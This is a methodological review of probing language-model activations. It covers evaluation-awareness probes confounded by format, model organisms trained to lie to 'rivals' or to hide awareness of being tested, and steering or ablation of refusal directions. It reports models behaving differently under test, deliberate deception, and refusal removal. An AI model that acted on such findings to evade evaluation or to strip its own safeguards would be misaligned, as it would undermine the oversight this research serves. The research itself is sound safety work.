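Researchers have worked hardest to separate a property from wording, layout and source in studies of evaluation awareness, which is whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Developers care about this because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass a safety evaluation and still cause harm in use. Probes for evaluation awareness have the same problem as probes for harm. Test questions usually look different from ordinary users' messages, so a probe for "this is a test" can succeed by detecting multiple-choice layout.

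### The claim and its baselines

Nguyen and colleagues made their preferred probe from pairs of texts in which the model was asked whether it knew it was being evaluated. One text in each pair ended with "Yes" and the other with "No", and the probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two answers. They tested it on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment, meaning ordinary use. The AUROC of 0.816 given earlier came from this test. Besides prompt length, they tried the number of special characters as a baseline, which reached 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation and that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the distinction internally.

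They then applied the probe to four datasets used to test models for deception. It classified 100% of the insider trading prompts as tests, along with 94% of the deliberate underperformance prompts, 81% of the role-play prompts, and 37% of the prompts in a dataset called AI Liar. They inferred that many safety evaluations may already look artificial to the model.

The two baselines were too weak to rule out format. SAD's testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on the counts of 725 words and reached an AUROC of 0.993 on new prompts from the same set. The classifier associated words such as "choice" with testing, and words such as "write" and "me" with deployment. This result shows that any direction correlated with multiple-choice format would score well on these data. It doesn't show that word counts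 are a better detector than the probe, because the classifier learned from SAD's labels and the probe did not. Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it could also classify benchmark-like maths questions from real users as tests.

### Crossing context with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses a 2 × 2 design to separate a prompt's context from its format. Context is the prompt's purpose, either evaluation or deployment, and format is its layout.

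| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three academic test sets | Users' requests from ShareGPT, after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them as test questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats |

Ordinary data fall mainly in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Devbunova trained a standard probe on those two cells and a paired probe on all four. Both probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova sampled the messages to match the questions' lengths. The table gives the share of prompts that each layer-24 probe classified as evaluation.

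| Probe | Benchmark, evaluation | Casual, evaluation | Benchmark, deployment | Casual, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The crossed design lets researchers calculate a separate effect for each property, as Luo and colleagues did for intent and wrapping. For the standard probe, changing the format from casual to benchmark raises the share by 98.8 points among evaluation prompts and 94.5 among deployment prompts, an average of 96.7. Changing the context from deployment to evaluation raises it by 4.3 points in benchmark format and not at all in casual format, an average of 2.2. For the paired probe, the effect is 2.9 points for format and 95.7 for context.

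When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal academic tone but kept them free-form, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it was responding to layout and not to formality. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites contained accidental answers. Removing these raised the false-positive rate from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so the leaked answers had made the effect look smaller than it was.

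Devbunova's experiment shows what a probe learns from an ordinary mix of benchmark questions and chat messages, but it does not measure how much Nguyen and colleagues' probe depends on format. Their direction came from pairs with the same layout, so format could not separate the two classes in their training data. Format became a confound when they tested the probe on SAD prompts.

One could also object to calling the 94.5% an error. Real users rarely phrase a request for help as a multiple-choice question, so a model might reasonably take such a prompt for a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to classify the context of the same crossed prompts, and the best model's AUROC was 0.622. Several models that had done well on ordinary transcripts classified the crossed prompts by format, labelling benchmark-style prompts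 as evaluation regardless of their origin. If the aim is to detect what the model takes the prompt to be, a probe that also classifies by format may be right about the model even when it disagrees with the label.

### What the paired probe may have learned

The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% may reflect where the requests came from rather than a real context signal. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation cell does, so a probe could pass the whole test by detecting whether a request came from ShareGPT. Devbunova tested the paired probe on a held-out fifth of the same pooled data, where that rule works as well as it did in training.

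The probe could also use other cues. DeepSeek-V3 wrote every deployment prompt in benchmark format and none of the evaluation prompts, so its style could identify that cell. The MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the two cells used for standard training. Each MuTual line is the first line of a conversation, without the rest of the dialogue or the test question about it, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a test. The paired probe still classified 100% of these lines as evaluation, more likely because it detected features of MuTual than because it detected evaluation.

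A result in Devbunova's appendix supports this suspicion. Both probes classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although researchers built these collections to test models. One could defend the paired probe's result because a bare harmful request may look like something a user would type, but a line of casual dialogue may look like that too.

Devbunova describes the MuTual cell as a proxy and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness. The experiment is good evidence that probes trained the standard way pick up layout, but weak evidence that paired training makes them pick up context. A stronger version would draw each cell from several sources, use the same rewriting model in all four cells, and test the probe on sources excluded from its training.

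### Labels that agree throughout training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for two labels that agree on every training example. No fitting method can then determine which label the probe should track, because both supply the same training data. In Devbunova's standard training, benchmark format and evaluation are aliased. Paired training separates those two, but "comes from ShareGPT" and "deployment" remain aliased.

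Jayabahu studied the problem in a game where every label is known. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials the two columns are identical, so a truth probe fitted there is also a probe for the prescribed answer. On rival trials they are opposites, so a probe that ranks trials by truth with an AUROC of *a* must rank them by prescribed answer with an AUROC of 1 − *a*, whatever the model does.

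The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B models that Jayabahu had trained with rewards to lie to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still easy to decode, and the low score alone does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it. In the mixed data, the truth and the prescribed answer differ on every rival trial, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer gets those trials wrong.

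The mixed fit also used about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. A shortage of examples would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5, not 0, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal. The more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe might read a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which copying would not explain, but the model in that version lied to rivals only part of the time.

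When format and the property of interest are aliased, a probe can still fit the intended property. In a Llama-3.1-8B model that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit, the probe fitted on ally trials still ranked rival trials by truth, with an AUROC of 0.815. But a researcher can't use ordinary validation to determine whether a probe has fitted the property or the format. Jayabahu fitted two probes on one Llama-3.1-8B model, each with a different system prompt, and tested both with one of those prompts. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

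Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the system prompt without changing the model's weights. When he fitted a new probe for each version, the AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A frozen probe, fitted on another version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent difference between prompts therefore came from refitting the probe.

Separating the labels shows what a direction predicts, but not whether it affects the model's answers. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the mixed-fit direction to the activations at doses up to 1.35 times the typical activation size made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a similarly trained Qwen model, a dose of 2.18 times the typical size changed many answers.

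### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

Each new prompt contrast also produces a new probe. Researchers who compare evaluation awareness across models usually choose just one contrast, and their results conflict. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that probe scores rise with model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 11 models and found no such trend. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC at any layer fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion, and partly recovered in larger models.

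Noël tested whether wording alone could produce such a conflict. He paired each of six texts that present a prompt as an evaluation with each of six that present it as deployment, which gave 36 contrasts with byte-identical task text. He computed a difference-of-means direction from each contrast and scored it on the SAD prompts by the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. The table shows three contrasts in four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the same evaluation text, which says that an oversight team is watching the session.

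| Deployment text describes | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service answering an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size if they happened to choose the agent text, but that it shrinks if they chose the private chat. Noël picked these three to make the point, but the correlation also varied widely over all 36 contrasts, from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

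A correlation across four models could easily be noise. To check, Noël split the SAD prompts into halves and calculated the slope for each contrast in each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, so most of the variation between contrasts would recur with new prompts of the same kind. The correlations that Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek found both lie within the range from the 36 contrasts. Wording could therefore have produced their disagreement, but they also studied different models, and this experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

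The directions depend on wording in the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. When Noël kept the wording fixed and built directions from different halves of the task texts, their cosine was 0.9995. When he changed the wording, it averaged 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so the contrasts share something. But most of each direction is specific to its wording, which can't be seen by comparing directions across task texts alone.

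### Why more items do not help

Noël used generalizability theory, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Psychologists developed it for measurements that depend on choices such as which examiner marks a test. In the Qwen2.5 data, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance.

Only some of the remainder affects a comparison between models. If one wording raised every model's score by 0.05, it would not change their order. The order changes when a wording favours some models over others, as the private chat favoured the smallest model in the table above. This is the interaction between model and wording. The generalizability coefficient compares the variance between models with the variance that can disturb their order:

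*Eρ*² = *σ*²<sub>m</sub> / (*σ*²<sub>m</sub> + *σ*²<sub>mw</sub>/*k* + *σ*²<sub>mi</sub>/*n* + *σ*²<sub>res</sub>/*kn*).

*k* is the number of wordings and *n* is the number of item sets, which are groups of test prompts. The coefficient is 1 if repeating the study with new wordings and items would always give the same differences between models, and close to 0 if the differences come almost entirely from the choice of wordings and items. The table uses values chosen to approximate Noël's results, with the variance between models set to 1.

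| Source of variance | Value | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model (*σ*²<sub>m</sub>) | 1 | – |
| Model × wording (*σ*²<sub>mw</sub>) | 46 | More wordings |
| Model × item set (*σ*²<sub>mi</sub>) | 3.4 | More items |
| Remainder (*σ*²<sub>res</sub>) | 5 | Either |

With one wording and one item set, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5) = 0.018. Adding items without limit removes the last two terms but raises the coefficient only to 1/47 = 0.021. Every new item uses the same wording, so the advantage that wording gives certain models does not average out. With four item sets and unlimited wordings, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 3.4/4) = 0.54. Noël reports 0.018, 0.021 and 0.541.

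Researchers often aim for a coefficient of 0.80 by convention. Noël estimates that this would take about nine wordings if models differ as much as published scores suggest. If they differ only as much as he measured in Qwen2.5, no number of wordings would be enough with the items he used. The 36 contrasts made from six evaluation texts and six deployment texts are not independent wordings, and analysing them as if they were raised the coefficient for the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

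The 0.8% comes from four small models in one family, which may differ little in evaluation awareness. If so, even a good instrument would attribute a small share of the variance to the model. When Noël repeated the experiment on the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families, the interaction with wording was again larger than the interaction with items, but coefficients varied from 0.012 to 0.263. These results still support sampling more wordings, but not applying the exact figures to other models.

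### Holding the source fixed

Later studies of evaluation awareness report strong probe performance, but some of the evidence disappears when the comparison is limited to one source. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on SAD prompts and tested it on held-out prompts that a language model had rewritten. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even for a model whose own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8% after the rewriting. They conclude that rewriting makes the model's answers worse but leaves an internal signal intact. But word counts separate the original SAD classes almost perfectly, so the probe may have detected vocabulary or subject matter that survived the rewriting. Testing the same probe on the four crossed cells would be more informative.

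*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built directions from 16 matched pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each of six models, at least one layer separated real chats in WildChat from questions in MASK, a test of honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7. The training pairs control for format, but the test does not, because it again compares a benchmark with a collection of chats.

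They also tested the probe within MASK, where every prompt comes from the same source. Another language model judged whether each answer showed signs that the tested model knew it was under evaluation, and the researchers correlated this judgement with the probe score. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. Few answers contained such signs, which limits how high the correlation can be. If 5% do, even a probe that ranks all of them at the top reaches only about 0.38. The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was lower than the best from a random direction.

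A model may recognise a test without saying so, so labels based on its statements can miss cases. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create better labels using a model organism, which is a model trained to have a trait that researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was under evaluation, and to avoid discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The sign then labels each prompt by the model's reaction rather than by its source dataset.

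Donnelly and colleagues tested how well probes fitted on the original model predicted the sign within each of four datasets, using the activation just before the model began to reason. Four directions came from contrasting prompts, including one built from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. These four directions had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, and all were below chance on WildChat. The best probe, trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned tests, had a median AUROC of 0.661.

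The direction from the 16 pairs scored 0.931 on BIG-Bench Hard but between 0.44 and 0.49 on the other three datasets. Every BIG-Bench Hard prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A trivial feature of the text can therefore be confounded with the label even within a single dataset.

These failures count against the probes, but the label also has weaknesses. The sign mostly follows cues that make a prompt look like a test question, and it hardly appears on harmful requests, even when the original model mentioned being tested on them. The probes also had to transfer from the original model to one that training had altered. Donnelly and colleagues studied only one model organism, and a probe that misses its sign might still detect another kind of awareness.

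### A protocol for format and safety outcome

The same methods apply to the question the verse study raised, whether activations contain a signal for safety outcome that is separate from format. However, a researcher controls which requests are put into verse but not which ones the model answers unsafely. She can therefore cross format with the request in advance, but can cross it with the outcome only after the model has answered.

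Suppose she starts with 500 harmful requests from several collections. Four writers, possibly language models, each write every request once in prose and once in verse, which gives 4,000 prompts in matched pairs. The same writers need to produce both formats. If she used the original requests as prose and had one model write all the poems, that model's style would be completely confounded with verse, just as DeepSeek-V3's style identified one of Devbunova's cells. Four writers are too few for a fine comparison between models, but enough to reveal a result that depends on a single writer.

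The model answers each prompt, and a judge labels the answers. If about 10% of the prose prompts and 47% of the verse prompts draw unsafe answers, as in the verse study, she has 200 unsafe answers to prose prompts and 940 to verse prompts. She then samples 200 prompts from each combination of format and outcome. In this balanced set of 800, format does not help predict the outcome, so a verse detector has an AUROC of 0.5.

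| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 200 of 1,800 | 200 of 200 |
| Verse | 200 of 1,060 | 200 of 940 |

The researcher keeps all versions of a request in one fold and also leaves out one writer for each test, so the probe is tested on new requests from a writer who is not in the training data. She chooses the layer and the regularization penalty within the training folds. She also fits a baseline on the same folds using only prompt length and word counts, and reports the difference between the probe and the baseline with a confidence interval. She calculates the interval by resampling whole requests, because the eight versions of a request are not independent observations.

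The researcher fits one probe on prose and another on verse, and tests each on both formats. If each probe does well on its own format but no better than chance on the other, that would mean the probes rely on different cues. An AUROC well below 0.5 on the other format would mean that the same cue predicts opposite outcomes in verse and prose, as attention to figurative language may have done in the verse study. With 200 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.03, or somewhat more because versions of the same request resemble one another. This is precise enough to detect a moderate signal, but not to rank two formats whose scores differ by 0.03.

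A probe for topic could pass all these tests, and it could also have predicted the outcome in the verse study. The four versions in each format provide a way to check for this. For some requests, the model will answer one writer's poem and refuse another's. The researcher can calculate the AUROC using only such pairs, which have the same request and format but different outcomes. The table shows what to expect from a probe that detects a single property.

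| Test | Detects verse | Detects topic | Detects outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, original proportions | About 0.7 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Balanced cells | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Same request, same format | 0.5 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

A probe that passes the last test may still respond to how bluntly each version states the request, since blunt versions probably draw more refusals. Bluntness shows in the wording, so a word-count baseline should catch much of it. If the probe does no better than that baseline on these pairs, the researcher has no evidence that the activations reveal anything the text doesn't.

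Finally, she fits a probe on prose and verse together, freezes it, and tests it on requests in a format it wasn't trained on, such as scenes from a play. She reports AUROC as well as accuracy, in case only the threshold fails to transfer. The result might be different for other formats, such as letters or legal documents. With five formats in the study, she can leave each one out in turn. She should report all five scores, because an average of 0.70 could mean that every format is close to 0.70, or that verse reaches 0.95 and plays are at chance.

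## Does the model use the information that a probe can decode?

A probe and the model's later layers take the same activation as input but may depend on different parts of it. Two small networks illustrate this.

In the first network, each activation consists of a harm number (1 for a harmful request, 0 for a harmless one) and a verse number (1 for verse, 0 for prose). The output layer gives the harm number a weight of 1 and the verse number a weight of 0, and the network refuses if the weighted sum exceeds 0.6. A linear probe can predict the format with 100% accuracy, but the format has no effect on whether the network refuses.

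The second network works like the contrived model used earlier to show the limits of linear probes. It has the same two numbers but refuses when exactly one of them is 1, a rule known as exclusive-or. Its next layer computes

refusal = max(0, harm − verse) + max(0, verse − harm).

This rule determines every answer, but no linear probe can decode it from the two numbers. To find out what either network uses, a researcher has to change the numbers and see whether the answer changes.

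### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, the activations would misrepresent a harmless question about killing the lights if they showed the pattern that normally goes with harmful requests and the model refused to answer. One way to test the last condition is to insert the "harmful" pattern while the model processes a harmless request and see whether the model treats the request as harmful.

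A probe can decode information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense could not help. Probes still recovered the property. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with, so its presence was weak evidence that the task required it.

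In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) measured use more directly by removing a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and checking how much worse the model became at predicting missing words. If the predictions do not get worse, the model did not need the property to make them. As Tiwari and colleagues summarise the finding, a probe's accuracy for a property need not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

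### Four ways to change an activation

Steering adds a vector to the activation during a run:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

The vector *v* is usually a probe's direction or a difference of means, and *α* sets the strength. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered the language of a model's answers, which is a matter of format. At each layer, Srivastav took the principal component that best separated English from Chinese sentences and scaled it so that *α* = 1 moves an activation by the typical distance between the two languages. With *α* = 3 at layer 17 of Qwen3.5-2B, 94.9% of the characters in answers to English prompts were Chinese, compared with none before steering. This is evidence that a push of that size at that layer is enough to change the language, but it does not show that the model relies on the same direction without steering.

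Directional ablation removes a component instead of adding one. For a direction *v* of length 1 and an average activation *μ*,

*h*′ = *h* − [*v*·(*h* − *μ*)]*v*.

Many researchers leave out *μ*, which sets the component to zero instead of to its average. If the behaviour changes, the component was contributing something that the rest of the network did not replace. If nothing changes, the model may not use the component or may have the same information elsewhere. Srivastav's results illustrate the second possibility. Answers to Chinese prompts were 89.0% Chinese, and ablating the language direction in early or middle layers did not change that figure. Ablating it at the last layer reduced the figure to 17.6%. The earlier layers may well carry the language information, but later layers could have recovered it from what the ablation left.

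Linear concept erasure aims to remove everything that any linear classifier could use, which takes more than deleting one probe's direction. Suppose two independent columns follow bell curves within each class, with class means 2 apart in both columns and a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Logistic regression would give the first column about four times the weight of the second and reach an AUROC of about 0.94. If that probe's direction were ablated, a new probe could still reach 0.70. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeatedly fitted a classifier and removed its direction until the classifiers failed.

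Belrose and colleagues (2023) found a one-step solution, called LEACE. For two classes whose means differ by *δ*, it amounts to

*h*′ = *h* − *δ* [*δ*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>(*h* − *μ*)] / [*δ*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*δ*],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Both class means then equal *μ*, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation. A change in behaviour after erasure shows that the model needed something the procedure removed. A lack of change shows less, because a non-linear reader, such as the model's next layer, may still be able to extract the property.

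Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on prompt B, saves its activation at a chosen layer and position, and puts it in place of the corresponding activation during a run on prompt A. To patch only the component along *v*, she uses

*h*′ = *h<sub>A</sub>* + [*v*·(*h<sub>B</sub>* − *h<sub>A</sub>*)]*v*.

If the answer to A then becomes the answer to B, the copied part was sufficient to produce the difference in that context.

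Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used patching to examine what can be learned about a model's decision from its written-out reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B solved puzzles in which it named several candidate answers before settling on one. At the token before it first named a wrong candidate, a probe predicted that candidate's name with 96.6% accuracy. A probe for the final answer reached only 22.1%, where chance was 18.6%. In this task, a probe that seems to detect the model's decision may therefore be detecting the name the model is about to write. The result did not hold on multiple-choice questions with a different model and probe, where the final answer was easier to decode than the next option.

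Han and colleagues then replaced the activation just before the model named one candidate with an activation from just before it named another. The model wrote the second name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without patching. They call the experiment exploratory and acknowledge that the main effect is close to expected, because an activation just before a name has to carry what later layers need to produce it. The patch locates that information at a layer and position but doesn't isolate the part of the activation that matters.

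### A causal test can keep the confound

In the first toy network, verse has no effect on refusal. Suppose harmful requests in the training data were mostly verse, and a probe for verse gave equal weight to both numbers. The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, would be about (0.71, 0.71), with the harm number first.

Adding this direction to a harmless prose request changes its activation from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and the network refuses. Ablating it from a harmful prose request, with *μ* left out, changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the network stops refusing. A researcher who called the direction "verse" would conclude from both tests that verse causes refusals. The tests correctly measure the direction's effect, but its name comes from the training labels, so the tests don't remove the confound.

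Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved more generally, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, that a probe is likely to use other features even when a concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Erasing what the probe uses can therefore leave part of the concept in place and damage features that the model needs for something else. LEACE does not prevent this damage. If verse and harm occur together in the data, the difference between the mean activations for verse and prose includes a difference in harm, so erasing one erases part of the other. An intervention therefore needs data with the same crossed design as a probe does.

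### Size, direction and unfamiliar activations

Any large enough change can alter a model's answer, so researchers compare the direction they care about with random directions of the same length:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖Δ*h*‖*r*,

where ‖Δ*h*‖ is the size of the original change and *r* is a random vector of length 1. Srivastav's controls gave a clear result at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B. With *α* = 5, answers to English prompts were 99.4% Chinese after steering along the language direction and 2.7% Chinese after random pushes of the same size. In the last layers of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, random pushes also changed the language to some extent.

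A random direction controls for the size of the push but not for confounds. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a random push barely affects harm, topic or any other particular property. In the toy example, the mislabelled verse direction would have a much larger effect than a random one. Directions for known alternatives, such as prompt length or topic, would be a stricter control.

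Interventions can also produce activations unlike any that the model forms by itself. In Srivastav's comparison, *α* = 5 moves an activation five times the usual distance between English and Chinese. Values of 2 or 3 also overshoots the usual distance, so an effect at those strengths does not show what the ordinary difference between the languages does at that layer. At the last layer, strong steering often made the model repeat itself, so Srivastav measured repetition as well as language.

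Steering can also change content, even when the text stays fluent. Srivastav says the interventions preserve meaning, but one example casts doubt on this. Before steering, the model described a doctor's statement about diabetes research. After steering, it answered in Spanish that it hoped the information would be useful and asked what the question was about. A score that measures only the output language would count this as a complete success.

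Patching in real activations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an activation that is ordinary at one position can be disruptive at another. When Han and colleagues took donor activations from random positions as a control, the model rarely wrote the name they had targeted, but the share of cases in which it wrote the original name fell from 99.8% to 52.4%. When they took the donor from another mention of the same candidate, the model still wrote the original name in 98.2% of cases.

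### A path that ordinary prompts do not use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a subtler problem with patching part of an activation. For example, a network's activation might contain two numbers. The first is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but it has no effect on the output. The second would cause a refusal if it rose above 0.5, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt.

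If a researcher now patches the component along (0.71, 0.71) from a harmful request, (1, 0), into a run on a harmless one, (−1, 0), the network refuses. The activations differ by (2, 0), and the component of that difference along the chosen direction is (1, 1), so the patched activation is (0, 1), and its second number has risen to 1. Harm has no effect on this network's output for ordinary prompts, yet the researcher appears to have found the direction through which harm causes refusal.

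Patching each number separately would reveal the mistake, because neither change affects the answer. Patching the whole activation would also help, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged. The effect appears only when the patch changes a mixture of a number that has no influence and a number that never normally varies. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in real language models. They recommend that researchers find further evidence about the path through the network before interpreting a successful subspace patch as an explanation.

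### When a null result means nothing

If an intervention changes nothing, the model may not use the targeted information, or the intervention may have been too weak or badly aimed. A positive control separates these possibilities by applying the method to a case where it should work.

Han and colleagues included such a check in a steering experiment. They wanted to push a model's activations towards a different answer while it was reasoning, using a push 40% as long as the activation. They first tried this at the point where the model writes its answer, which should be the easiest place to change it. None of 400 answers changed. The same method changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere in the text, so the code was clearly having some effect. But because the method didn't work even at the answer, they declared the whole experiment uninterpretable instead of reporting that the probe's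 direction had no causal role.

Probes need positive controls too. To check whether the final-answer probe could detect a signal, Han and colleagues added the correct answer's embedding to the activations and retrained the probe. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 97.5% with the embedding at full strength, to 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and to 24.9% at about a thirtieth. The probe could therefore detect even a weak signal of this form, but this test can't rule out that the model may encode its answer in some other way.

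Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, also report a null result, but with a less decisive control. They studied whether a model distinguishes gains and losses that are still open from those already settled, a distinction that affects how much risk people take. In Gemma 3 4B, a difference-of-means direction from 756 pairs of prompts separated the two kinds of situation, including on new prompts. They then steered the model along this direction when asking it to choose a wager of up to 1,000 francs.

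The average wager rose by about 12 francs with a push of strength 50 towards "open", and by about 7 with an equally strong push towards "settled". The median change was zero in both cases. Opposite pushes should have opposite effects if the direction controls the wager, so this is evidence against a simple causal role. An increase of one standard deviation along the direction went with a wager 84 francs higher, but the difference fell to 5 francs, indistinguishable from zero, after controlling for features of the prompt such as its domain and the amounts involved.

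In their positive control, they asked the model directly whether each situation was open or settled. Steering at a strength of 100 raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 12.0%. The direction used in this test came from a larger set of prompts, some of which contained the instructions twice. Since steering hardly changed even the judgement most closely related to the direction, the result on wagers can't establish that the model ignores the distinction. A similar doubt applies to Jayabahu's failed attempt to make a Gemma model truthful by steering.

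### Detecting harm and refusing

The best-known causal result about safety comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, all now old, they computed the direction from the mean activation on harmless instructions to the mean activation on harmful ones. Ablating this direction throughout a model largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, so the direction passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

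The direction's meaning was less clear. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so this comparison can barely separate harm from refusal. A direction could pass these tests either by making the model judge a request harmful or by producing a refusal directly.

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by using the difference between token positions described earlier. They took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. They then added a question about whether the request was harmful, to which a model that judged it harmful would answer yes. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make models judge harmless requests harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement that the request was harmless.

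The harmfulness direction comes closer to meeting all of Harding's conditions, because changing it can make a model treat a harmless request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This may explain why some poems succeeded against Qwen3-14B, but nobody has steered that model along the harmfulness and refusal directions while it processed them.

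Researchers can also intervene on format and check whether the safety outcome changes. Srivastav gave Llama-3.2-1B a harmful request, which it refused in Spanish. Steering along the language direction changed the answer to a refusal in English, so the format changed but the safety outcome did not. A similar result for verse would be useful, but this is a single example. Showing that language and refusal are independent in this model would require refusal rates across many harmful requests.

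Researchers have also used the refusal direction as a practical tool, sometimes in a looser form. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) wanted a chat model to explain why requests were harmful instead of giving stock refusals. They ablated the average activation for refusals without subtracting an average for other answers, so the direction also included whatever refusals share with ordinary text. They also fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples. The share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers with stock openings fell from 93.9% to 0.2%, but we can't tell from the combined change how much the ablation contributed.

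### Taking a truth probe apart

If a probe's direction affects behaviour, its largest weights might show which features the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by asking the model whether factual statements were true or false and instructing it to answer incorrectly. At layer 20, a truth direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

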